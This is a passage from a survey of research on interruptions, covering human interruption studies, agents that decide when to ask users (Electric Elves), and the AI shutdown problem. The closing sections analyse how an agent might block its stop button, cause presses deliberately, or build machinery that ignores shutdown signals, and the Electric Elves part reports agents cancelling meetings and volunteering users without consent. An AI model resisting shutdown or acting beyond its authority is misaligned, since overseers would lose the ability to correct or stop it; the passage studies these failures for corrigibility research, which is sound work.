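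- *Negotiated*: the robot announces that it needs attention, and the person chooses when to respond.
- *Mediated*: another device, such as a personal digital assistant, decides when the robot may interrupt.
- *Scheduled*: the robot may interrupt only at fixed times, such as every fifteen minutes.

McFarlane compared the methods in an experiment with 36 people, and gives the full results in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002). The participants played a video game in which diplomats jumped from a building and stretcher-bearers had to bounce each of them three times to safety. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions. In each interruption, the player had to match shapes or colours in a puzzle that covered the game while it kept running.

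In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each puzzle and the player pressed a key to open it. The mediated version held puzzles back while many jumpers were on the screen. The scheduled version presented puzzles every 25 seconds.

| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Getting puzzles right | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Leaving few puzzles undone | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
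| Answering puzzles promptly | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Pleasing the player | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

Players who chose when to handle interruptions saved the most jumpers but put off the puzzles. McFarlane recommends this approach, called negotiation, unless small delays in handling the interruption are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better.

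McFarlane's result casts doubt on the approach of Horvitz and his colleagues, in which the program chooses when to interrupt. Players did better when they chose the moment themselves than when a mediator chose it, even though the mediator knew exactly how many jumpers were on the screen, while an office program has to guess how busy its user is. However, players in the negotiated version could do one puzzle and return to the game, while in every other version they had to clear all the waiting puzzles first. Some of the advantage may come from being free to leave an interruption rather than from choosing when it starts.

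Not every player wanted the choice, either. Of the 35 who gave a valid ranking, 17 ranked negotiation first and five ranked it last. McFarlane noticed that some players seemed to keep track of the game in their heads while it was hidden, and fitted single puzzles into gaps. Others waited for the game to go quiet and then worked through all the queued puzzles.

### Interrupting between subtasks

In 1986 Miyata and Norman suggested that people have more attention to spare between the steps of a task than during them. If so, a program should interrupt between steps. But every step divides into smaller steps, so a designer has to decide which of these breaks are suitable for interruptions.

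For *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had twenty-five people watch recordings of three tasks (correcting a document, summarising a film clip and finding a publication online) and list the large and small steps in each. The researchers predicted that the best moments for an interruption would lie between steps that most observers had listed, and the worst in the middle of steps that few had listed. Sixteen other people then did the tasks. A full-screen news item, for which they had to choose a headline, appeared at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all.

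Annoyance was 56% lower at the best moments than at the worst, and 43% lower than at random moments. Participants also reported less frustration, time pressure and mental effort, and thought the program was more respectful of their work. Timing had no significant effect on how well they thought they had done.

It also did not measurably affect how long they took to resume, as *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) notes in its review of this work.

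The choice of moments may explain some of the difference in annoyance. In the film and search tasks, the best moment came when the participant had little left to do except save the file. People may mind an interruption less when they have nearly finished, whether or not they are at a boundary. Adamczyk and Bailey found no sign that the effect differed between the three tasks, but with sixteen participants they could easily have missed a difference.

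Other experiments did find an effect on performance. *Opportune moments* lists several in which interruptions between subtasks harmed the main task less, including one by Bailey and Konstan (2006) that used short tasks such as adding, counting and reading. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* summarizes work in which people programming a video recorder resumed fastest if the interruption came just before a new stage. Iqbal and Bailey tracked mental load by measuring people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. In their studies from 2005 to 2008, the load fell between subtasks, and it fell further after more complex ones.

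The 2025 paper also tests this explanation with a new experiment. Forty-eight students made six quick judgements about digits in a fixed order, such as whether a digit was odd or even. Sometimes another task interrupted them for two or four seconds before the second, third or fourth judgement. The researchers expected people to remember the six judgements as two groups of three, so an interruption between the groups, before the fourth judgement, should do the least harm. Interruptions before the third judgement should have been especially harmful in sequences where that judgement repeated the first, because going back to a rule one has just dropped takes extra effort.

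Interruptions before the third judgement did the most harm in both kinds of sequence, so the predicted difference in mental load did not explain why timing mattered. The paper discusses another possible explanation, based on memory, in which an interruption makes people lose track of where they are in a sequence.

The same paper gives a reason to revise Gillie and Broadbent's conclusion that an interruption's length does not matter. Many later experiments found that people resume more slowly and make more errors after longer interruptions. According to one prominent theory, people's memory of what they were about to do fades fastest in the first few seconds. Gillie and Broadbent's shortest interruptions lasted thirty seconds, so most of the fading may already have happened by the time they ended.

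### Where the measures disagree

Adamczyk and Bailey found that interruptions at the worst moments annoyed people much more than interruptions at the best moments, but people did not take much longer to resume their task. These results make a strong case for waiting for a task boundary to reduce annoyance, but they do not justify waiting to save time.

Time to resume also leaves out the alerts that people do not answer. Iqbal and Horvitz found that only about a quarter of email notifications made people switch to their email at once. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues cite experiments in which an instant message disrupted people's work even when they ignored it.

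Errors can matter more than lost time or annoyance. McFarlane gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their pre-flight checklist with new taxiing instructions, and they never went back to it. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. By those other measures, the interruption would have seemed minor. According to *Opportune moments*, interruptions make people skip or repeat steps, but often don't affect how accurately they carry out each step. An experimenter who counts only mistakes within steps could therefore miss the kind of error the crew made.

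Self-ratings can be a poor guide to performance. McFarlane asked players to rate their anxiety, their motivation and the usefulness of each method from 0 to 10, and compared the answers with their performance. Of 567 correlations, none was above 0.5 and only three were above 0.4. The players' rankings of the methods were more informative, because players tended to save the most jumpers with the method they ranked first.

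If people are better at comparing interruptions than at pricing them, there is reason to doubt the prices they state. In the Interruption Workbench, marking a moment as low, medium or high is close to ranking it, so those labels may be more reliable than the dollar values attached to them. Horvitz and Apacible did not check the dollar values against lost time, errors or annoyance.

### Bounded deferral

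A program needs a less exact estimate of the cost of interrupting someone if it can wait until that person is free. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) analyses a rule that holds a message for a busy person until the person is free or a set time limit passes.

To find the best limit, Achlioptas and Horvitz let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person and assume that interrupting a free one costs nothing. The loss from seeing the message after a delay of t is f(t), and the probability that the person is still busy by then is g(t). With a limit of t, the expected cost is

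$$W(t) = [c + f(t)]\,g(t) + \int_0^t f(s)\,[-g'(s)]\,ds$$

The first term covers a person who stays busy up to the limit, and so suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers a person who becomes free at some earlier time s and suffers only the delay. When one differentiates this, the terms containing f(t)g′(t) cancel:

$$W'(t) = f'(t)\,g(t) + c\,g'(t)$$

Suppose that a busy person becomes free at a constant rate λ, so that g(t) = e^(−λt). Then

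$$W'(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,[f'(t) - \lambda c]$$

Each further minute of waiting loses f′(t) and brings a chance of about λ to save c. Waiting therefore pays as long as the message loses value more slowly than λc, and the best limit is the time at which f′(t) rises past λc. (In their general analysis, Achlioptas and Horvitz print W″ < 0 as the condition for this point, but a minimum needs W″ > 0.)

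For example, a message about a room change for a meeting in fifteen minutes loses little value at first and most of it around the start of the meeting. The value lost after t minutes is f(t) = 20 / (1 + e^(15−t)), which approaches a total of 20. Interrupting a busy person costs c = 8, and a busy person becomes free after ten minutes on average, so λ = 0.1 and λc = 0.8. The loss per minute passes 0.8 after 11.9 minutes.

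| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Alert at once | 8.0 |
| Wait until the person is free, but at most 11.9 minutes | 2.7 |
| Wait until the person is free, however long that takes | 4.5 |

The program also has to check the last row, because having no limit would be better if the message had less value to lose. Achlioptas and Horvitz turn these steps into a short algorithm, but it leaves out messages that lose value faster than λc from the moment they arrive. For those, the program should compare alerting at once with waiting without a limit.

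A limit on the wait never helps when the rates of loss are constant, as they are in the 1999 alert rule. The program should alert at once if the rate is above λc and wait until the person is free if it is below.

If busy spells are short, the program should hold most messages until the user is free. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, collected 4,803 busy spells from 113 colleagues over three working days. The colleagues defined when they were busy by writing rules based on the application in use and on conversation nearby. The average spell lasted only 43 seconds, which makes λ about 1.4 a minute. In the 1999 example, delaying the more urgent message cost 0.252 a minute, and interrupting a busy user cost 8. Waiting for that user to become free would cost about 0.18 on average. The program should therefore wait even if the true cost of the interruption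 were only 0.2, a fortieth of the original figure, so disagreements over how to measure that cost matter much less when busy spells are this short.

Horvitz and colleagues thought that messages would wait even less than these spells suggest, since most arrive partway through one. But a long spell catches more messages than a short one. From the mean of 43 seconds and the standard deviation of 52, the average wait for a message that arrives at a random busy moment comes to

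$$\frac{43^2 + 52^2}{2 \times 43} \approx 53 \text{ seconds}$$

That is still under a minute. A more serious doubt is that the rules may end a busy period too early. If a rule counts someone as busy only while a certain application is active, the busy period ends when they glance at another window, even if they are still concentrating.

Horvitz and colleagues also calculated how limits would have affected a week of email for two people. With a four-minute limit, alerts at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. These numbers were calculated from logs, without holding back anyone's mail, so they cannot show whether either person would have been less annoyed or got more done. The researchers then added limits to the PRIORITIES email program. Users could set a different limit for each level of urgency and see a forecast of how many interruptions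 they would get.

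## 2001 to 2013: agents that decide whether to interrupt a human partner

Horvitz and his colleagues built programs that interrupted people with alerts. An agent that acts on a person's behalf also has to interrupt that person to ask questions, and other people may have to wait for the answers. Researchers at the University of Southern California encountered this problem around 2000, when they gave the members of their own group software assistants that could reschedule meetings.

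### The first version of Electric Elves

The researchers called the system Electric Elves and each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. If a user was running late for a meeting, their Friday could delay it and alert the other Fridays, which notified their users. Friday could also volunteer its user for a research talk or order lunch. It tracked the user's location, partly by GPS, and asked questions through a box on the workstation screen, a Palm handheld computer or a mobile phone.

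Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday did, but constant questions would have been disruptive. If the user didn't answer, colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask. It recorded a dozen features of each situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). A standard learning algorithm, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask first.

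When the second tree said to ask, Friday waited indefinitely, even while the other participants stood around with no news. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied after five minutes, Friday acted on its own. Once the system was running around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
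- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, after another time-out and another generalisation from too few examples.

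The decision trees contained no costs, so Friday could not treat cancelling a meeting with the director as riskier than a five-minute delay. Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might eventually have learned to avoid such mistakes, but only from a very large amount of training data.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

In the second version, the agent planned further ahead. Scerri and colleagues point out that in earlier methods, including the 1999 alert rule, the agent chooses once between handing a decision to the human and waiting, or making it alone. They replaced this choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of who may decide and for how long. H(5)A means the human has five minutes to answer, after which the agent decides. The sequence can also include an action, D, that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting by fifteen minutes. In the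 strategy HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, gives the human more time, and finally decides alone if there is still no answer.

To compare strategies, the agent needs four things:

- the expected quality of a decision by each party, Q, which combines the chance of each possible decision with its value
- the probability density P(t) that the person answers at time t
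- the cost W(t) of leaving the decision open until time t
- the price of each D action and the time that it buys.

A decision at time t is worth its quality minus the cost of the wait. The expected utility of asking and waiting is the average of this over all the times at which the person might answer:

$$\text{EU} = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt$$

If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the average has two parts:

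$$\text{EU} = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + \Pr(\text{no answer by } T)\,[Q_A - W(T)]$$

Suppose a meeting starts in ten minutes. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6. Waiting carries no penalty until the meeting starts, then a penalty of 1 a minute. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and an hour on their Palm. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, 86% of users at a workstation reply within ten minutes, compared with 15% of those with a Palm.

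For the user at the workstation, asking and then deciding alone if no answer comes within ten minutes is worth 0.86 × 10 + 0.14 × 6 ≈ 9.5. If Friday keeps waiting for an answer, it always gets the better decision, but there is a 14% chance that the others will have to wait, for another five minutes on average, so this option is worth 10 − 0.14 × 5 ≈ 9.3.

| Strategy | User at workstation | User with Palm |
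|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask once and wait | 9.3 | −40.8 |
| Ask, then decide alone after ten minutes | 9.5 | 6.6 |

At the workstation the time limit hardly matters, but for the user with a Palm it prevents a very long wait.

Friday could also postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes when the first ten are up. Suppose this loses 1 unit of value. A user at the workstation who has not yet answered has a 95% chance of doing so in the extra time, and an answer would improve the decision by 4. The expected gain is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so Friday should postpone. For the user with a Palm, the chance is only 22% and the expected gain is 0.9, so Friday should decide alone. But if Friday's own decision were worth only 1, as it might be for an important meeting, an answer would improve it by 9, and the expected gain would be 0.22 × 9 ≈ 2, enough to justify postponing even with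 the Palm. This is roughly how the second version was meant to avoid cancelling the weekly research meeting, by postponing when a mistake would be serious.

The time limit is useful here because the cost of waiting rises when the meeting starts. If waiting cost 0.2 a minute from the beginning, Friday should always wait another five minutes for a user at the workstation, however long it had already waited, because the wait would cost 1 and bring an improvement of 4. With the Palm, the expected cost would be 12 and Friday should never ask. Scerri and colleagues prove that, in general, if costs do not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back. Achlioptas and Horvitz later found the same for limits on holding back alerts.

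In their own calculations for Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues assumed that the cost of waiting rises exponentially. For a small meeting with the user away from the department, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and then deciding alone scored 31.4, and asking and waiting scored about −60 million. The last figure results from the exponential curve and is not a realistic loss for a delayed meeting. With the user in the office, asking and waiting scored −277, whereas the milder costs in the example above make it almost as good as the best strategy. The case for limiting how long the agent waits is strong when the user is slow to answer, but when the user is in the office it depends heavily on the assumed cost of waiting.

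### Electric Elves in use

A strategy that suits a user at a desk may be wrong once that person leaves the building. Scerri and colleagues therefore had Friday treat each meeting as a Markov decision process with 2,800 states. Each state included the user's location, the time left and any earlier delays. The researchers supplied the probabilities and rewards, and a standard algorithm computed the best action for every state, so Friday did not learn by trial and error as the warehouse robot does. The rewards included a penalty for contacting the user, which was higher for a phone message than for a box on the screen.

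Users could also set rules that overrode the calculation. Some barred their Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask them in situations where they knew they would always answer.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four mistakes happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members sent each other very few emails about late meetings, but some disliked having their location posted on a web page. Some also started coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

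The system clearly worked better than the first version, but the expected-utility calculation may not account for all of the improvement. The designers assigned an infinite cost to delaying the same meeting a fourth time, which rules out 50 delays regardless of the other numbers. The users also included the designers, who knew how Friday worked and had reason to be patient with it.

Scerri and colleagues also varied the costs to see how often Friday would ask the user. As the cost of delaying a meeting increased, the number of states in which Friday asked rose and then fell. When the cost is low, a needless delay does little harm, so Friday can risk one without asking. Friday can also confidently rule out a delay when the cost is very high. The right choice is least clear between these extremes, so that is where Friday most needs the user's input.

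### The cost of bothering a user

Electric Elves assigned a fixed cost to asking a question through a given device, regardless of how many questions the user had already answered. Michael Fleming and Robin Cohen made the cost depend on those earlier questions. *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010) describes their model and a later one by Michael Cheng and Cohen.

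Fleming and Cohen's agent asks a question if the expected improvement in its decision is greater than the cost of the user's time and the cost of bothering the user. To estimate the second cost, it first adds up the "bother so far" (BSF):

$$\text{BSF} = \sum_I c(I)\,\beta^{\,t(I)}$$

Here c(I) is how bothersome interruption I was, t(I) is the time since then, and β is a number below 1 that makes old interruptions count for less. The sum includes the question that the agent is thinking of asking. The agent then combines this with the user's willingness to help, w, on a scale from 0 to 10:

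$$\text{Bother cost} = (10 - w) + \frac{1 - \alpha^{\text{BSF}}}{1 - \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1.26 - 0.05w$$

The first term is the cost of bothering the user at all. The second grows with recent interruptions, and α determines how. For a willing user α is below 1, so each further interruption adds less than the one before. For an unwilling user α is above 1, and each adds more:

| Willingness | Cost at BSF = 5 | Cost at BSF = 10 |
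|---|---|---|
| 9 (α = 0.81) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 (α = 1.16) | 14.9 | 29.3 |

Oddly, the formula can allow an agent to question a willing user without a break. With w = 9, the second term can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3, so the total stays below 6.3 however many questions the agent asks. An agent that expects each answer to be worth 7, after allowing for the user's time, could therefore keep asking. Real people would presumably become less willing, but the formula reflects this only if w changes.

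Cheng and Cohen's version takes account of what the user is doing. The initial cost is the product of three factors, for which Cheng suggests these values:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| User's state of attention (relaxed, neutral, busy) | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| User's unwillingness | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The agent then adds a cost for earlier questions. It multiplies each one's difficulty by β = 0.9 for every unit of time since it was asked, adds up the results, and raises the sum to the power 0.75 for a willing user, 1 for a neutral one and 1.25 for an unwilling one.

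Suppose a busy user answered questions of middling difficulty five and ten minutes ago, and the agent is considering another. With time in minutes, the earlier questions add up to 10 × 0.9⁵ + 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 9.4. For a neutral user, the new question costs 12.5 + 9.4 = 21.9. For a willing user it costs 11.6, and for an unwilling one 41.4. Whether the user is busy makes much less difference, since the cost for a relaxed neutral user would still be 16.9. This is surprising because the experiments on timing found that the moment of an interruption strongly affected how much it annoyed people.

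Cheng and Cohen also extended the strategies of Electric Elves to let an agent ask for information without handing over the decision. In one example, an agent must reschedule a talk by Ed. It asks Bob, the team leader, whether an early date matters more than one that suits Ed. If Bob chooses the early date, the agent picks the time itself. If Bob prefers a date that suits Ed, the agent asks Ed to pick, and decides alone if Ed doesn't answer in time. The strategy's value is the quality of the final decision minus the costs of waiting and of bothering people, averaged over all these paths.

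If several agents can question the same person, each will underestimate how much that person has recently been bothered unless it has a record of the others' questions. A separate program for each user could keep a shared record, but this would require more messages between the agents.

*A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother* (Cohen, Jung and colleagues, 2011) applied these models to hospital emergency rooms, where an agent has to choose which specialist to call for a patient. The approach improved the care of simulated patients. But the simulations could not test whether the formulas describe how annoyed real specialists get, and the suggested factors of 0.5, 1 and 2 are modelling choices rather than measurements.

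### Partners who each see part of the situation

In the bother models, a question bothers the person but improves the agent's decision. Ece Kamar, Ya'akov Gal and Barbara Grosz studied partners who have separate tasks but share the result. Their 2013 paper, *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, uses the example of a driver on the way home and an agent that plans shopping stops. The agent may know of a useful stop, and the driver may know that a road is blocked. Each can usually work alone, but sometimes one needs to interrupt the other.

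Planning for two partners with different information is extremely hard in general, because the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, or faster. Kamar and colleagues make it manageable by treating the two tasks as independent except when the partners exchange information. The agent can then calculate the value of each task with and without an interruption, and add up the differences:

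$$\text{Benefit} = (\text{change in the person's expected score}) + (\text{change in the agent's expected score})$$

They tested this in a game whose rules appear in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009). A person and a computer agent each move around a six-by-six board and earn 10 points whenever they reach their own goal. The goals move at random. The person can always see both goals, but the agent sees its own only at the start. After that, it tracks the probability that its goal is on each square, and these probabilities become less informative every round.

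Once per game, the agent can ask the person where its goal is. If the person agrees to answer, the agent learns the goal's current location and both players lose a round. If the person refuses, play continues. Each player receives the sum of both scores, so a person who expects to lose 3 points by standing still should accept if the agent can expect to gain 5.

The agent averages over all the places where its goal might be, while the person can see where it is. The agent can therefore reasonably make a request that is worth refusing, for instance because it is already heading the right way. Kamar and colleagues compared people's answers with the actual benefit, which people had enough information to work out.

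The researchers collected data from more than 700 games. The partner was always a computer, but they told some participants it was a person. When an interruption would clearly help or clearly harm the joint score, participants' responses mostly matched the model's recommendations. When the benefit or loss was small, participants gave too much weight to their own score and too little to their partner's, although only the joint score counted. In these close cases, they were also more willing to accept an interruption if they thought it came from a person.

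These departures from the model have little effect on the score in the game, because a person who refuses an interruption worth half a point loses only that half point, with no added penalty for refusing. Outside the game, the person has to stop and consider the request before refusing it, and the experiments on instant messages suggest that even an ignored interruption can disrupt work. An agent therefore has to consider how likely the person is to accept.

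Kamar and colleagues showed that an agent could learn to estimate the chance that a person would accept an interruption. They trained models on people's decisions, using features of the game and the calculated benefits. The best model combined data from all players with data from the individual player, and its predictions were almost 90% accurate.

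## 1999 to 2015: agents that stop their own plans, and agents indifferent to being stopped

The programs described so far interrupted people, but an agent can also interrupt its own work. In 1999, three reinforcement learning researchers worked out when it should. In their model, stopping early can only help the agent. When a person stops an agent, though, the agent usually does worse by its own measure, so a capable agent has a reason to avoid being stopped. Around 2010, researchers began looking for ways to remove that reason.

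### Options and when to break them off

In the reinforcement learning described earlier, an agent chooses one small action at a time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) lets it choose among longer courses of action, called *options*. An option consists of a policy, the states in which the agent can start following it, and the probability of ending the option in each state. A robot might have an option for docking with its battery charger. It can start this option whenever the charger is in sight, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

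Options can speed up planning, because the agent can reason from one room to the next instead of step by step. But an agent that has to finish every option wastes time. Let Q(s, o) be the value of carrying on with option o from state s, and V(s) the value of choosing again in that state, both on the assumption that the agent will finish every later option. The agent can compare the two at each step and break off the option whenever

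$$Q(s, o) < V(s)$$

Sutton and colleagues prove that this rule never lowers the value of the agent's policy in any state, and raises it in every state from which the agent has some chance of reaching a point where it would break off an option. The proof starts with an agent that may break off only its first option. If the agent finishes that option, its expected return is the same as it would have been without the rule. If it breaks off, its expected return rises from Q(s, o) to V(s). Letting the agent break off one option therefore can't lower the policy's value, and the same reasoning applies to each later option in turn, until the agent is free to break off any of them.

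In one example, an agent has to cross an open area in as few steps as possible. It has seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark and works only within a certain distance of it. An agent that goes all the way to each landmark on the best route needs 600 steps. One that switches as soon as another option is worth more needs 474. The best route without options takes 425 steps, so switching early removes almost three quarters of the extra steps.

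The saving is larger when the agent has to move a mass from rest at one point to rest at another. One option brings the mass to rest halfway, and a second takes it to the end. If the agent finishes the first option, it brakes almost to a standstill and speeds up again, and the whole trip takes more than 200 steps, compared with 121 if it interrupts that option early.

Sutton and colleagues call this a "nearly free improvement", because the agent already has both values from planning. Their model includes no penalty for switching, whereas the players in Gillie and Broadbent's adventure game often needed extra time to resume. The guarantee also depends on accurate values, and an agent with poor estimates may stop a plan it should have finished.

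An agent that follows this rule stops only when stopping serves its own goal. The warehouse robot would never come in from the rain under this rule, because its rewards don't depend on whether it gets wet. The operator has to stop it, and Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 scheme for doing so resembles an option that the operator, not the agent, starts.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example, explained in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so being turned off has a very low value by its own measure, and it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It would do this even without a fear of death, because it can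 work out that it can't pursue its goal while switched off.

Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 if it carries on and 0 if someone stops it, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press its stop button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If blocking the button reduces the payoff by 1, blocking is worth 9. The agent would block the button whenever the chance of a press was above 10%.

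The argument applies only to an agent that can foresee being stopped, can prevent it without losing too much reward, and values later rewards. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would not give up any immediate reward to stay switched on.

It also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, or comes close. Omohundro defends this by describing someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes energy driving in circles. He expects that a system able to modify itself will remove such weaknesses. But most people have inconsistent preferences and rarely lose much because of them, so the pressure on a machine to become a strict maximizer may be weak.

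Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals. Staying switched on could help the robot play chess but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how it weighs all its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever carrying on has a strictly higher value for it. That follows almost directly from the meaning of "optimal", so the disagreement is about how often advanced agents will value carrying on more than shutting down.

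Thorstad also examines a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which makes the assumptions explicit. Thornley considers an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent it from being pressed, or leave it alone. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

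An agent might also prefer to carry on unless it is asked to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when told to. This preference explains why the dog obeys, but the dog still has a reason to eat things where nobody can see. An agent that always obeys its stop button may likewise have a reason to keep people from pressing it.

### Utility indifference

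Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, doubt that penalizing an agent for interfering with its shutdown button would work, because the agent would still benefit from avoiding shutdown and so have a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster to stop its heating coil from burning the bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to interfere.

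Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a way to do this. He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity. A very capable AI could seize the detonator first. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan. It might still turn against humanity, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, so the person could use it.

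The method changes the agent's utility function. If u is the original utility of an outcome in which someone presses the button, the new utility is

$$v = u - (\text{expected } u \text{ if pressed}) + (\text{expected } u \text{ if not pressed})$$

The agent calculates both expectations from everything that has happened up to the button press. Subtracting the first cancels the value it expects from being stopped, and adding the second gives it the value it would have expected from carrying on. This compensation exists only in the agent's calculations, so nobody has to provide it. The designer also doesn't have to understand the original goal.

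For the agent that expects 10 from carrying on and 0 from being stopped, a press is now worth 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. The table compares this with other payments, if the chance of a press is 30% and the agent can make certain either that nobody presses the button or that somebody does, at a cost of 1:

| Value of being stopped | Leave the button alone | Block it | Cause a press | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
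| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 | Block |
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 4 | Block |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave alone |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 14 | Cause a press |

With a value of 10, preventing or causing the press only loses the agent 1, however likely the press is. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will give up some value to prevent a press if being stopped is worth too little to it, and to cause one if being stopped is worth too much. An incentive to cause a press could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

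As Soares and colleagues note, the payment doesn't have to be exact if the cost of interference is high. In this example, any payment between about 6.7 and 11.4 works at a cost of 1, but at a cost of 0.1 it has to be between about 9.7 and 10.1. The agent also has to keep recalculating the payment as its prospects change. If it wins a lottery and expects 50 from carrying on, a payment of 10 is far too low.

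### The 2015 conditions

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must make sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too. To study this mathematically, they use an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its utility function:

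1. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It should have no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It should have no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

In their model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. $U_N$ is the utility function for normal operation, and $U_S$ is one that rewards shutting down. They combine the two using a version of Armstrong's correction:

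$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if someone does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a_1]$$

This agent meets the first condition. The compensation f depends only on the earlier action, so after a press the agent can improve its score only by shutting down properly. Before a press, the value of each action equals $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a_1]$, whatever the chance of a press, so the agent behaves exactly as if it had its normal goal and believed that nobody would press the button.

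### Where indifference fails

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown signal takes a little extra work. With made-up values, the agent's calculation looks like this:

| | Machines obey the signal | Machines ignore it |
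|---|---|---|
| Normal value, $U_N$ | 9.9 | 10 |
| Value after a press, $U_S$ | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent prefers the machines that nobody can stop, because the compensation cancels the whole loss of 1,000. This choice violates the fourth condition, and Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make it however small the saving and however large the harm. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to repair a broken button or do any other work that is useful only in a shutdown.

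The agent can also gain by controlling when the button gets pressed. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would rise to 10. After tails, the agent would receive that 10 as compensation for the press. It would therefore give up almost 5 to have the arm. In a more serious case, it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would shut it down.

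In the earlier example, blocking the button changed only how likely a press was. The arm changes which outcomes come with a press, and this raises the average of the remaining outcomes. Armstrong had recommended tying the correction to an event with a fixed probability, such as the result of a quantum measurement. The agent could not make that result depend on the coin toss. But the person with the detonator is supposed to react to what the AI does, so their decision can't be independent of earlier events in the same way.

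The timing of the compensation also matters. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), compensation equal to the value the agent expects once it has reached the button can still leave it with an incentive to take a route that avoids the button.

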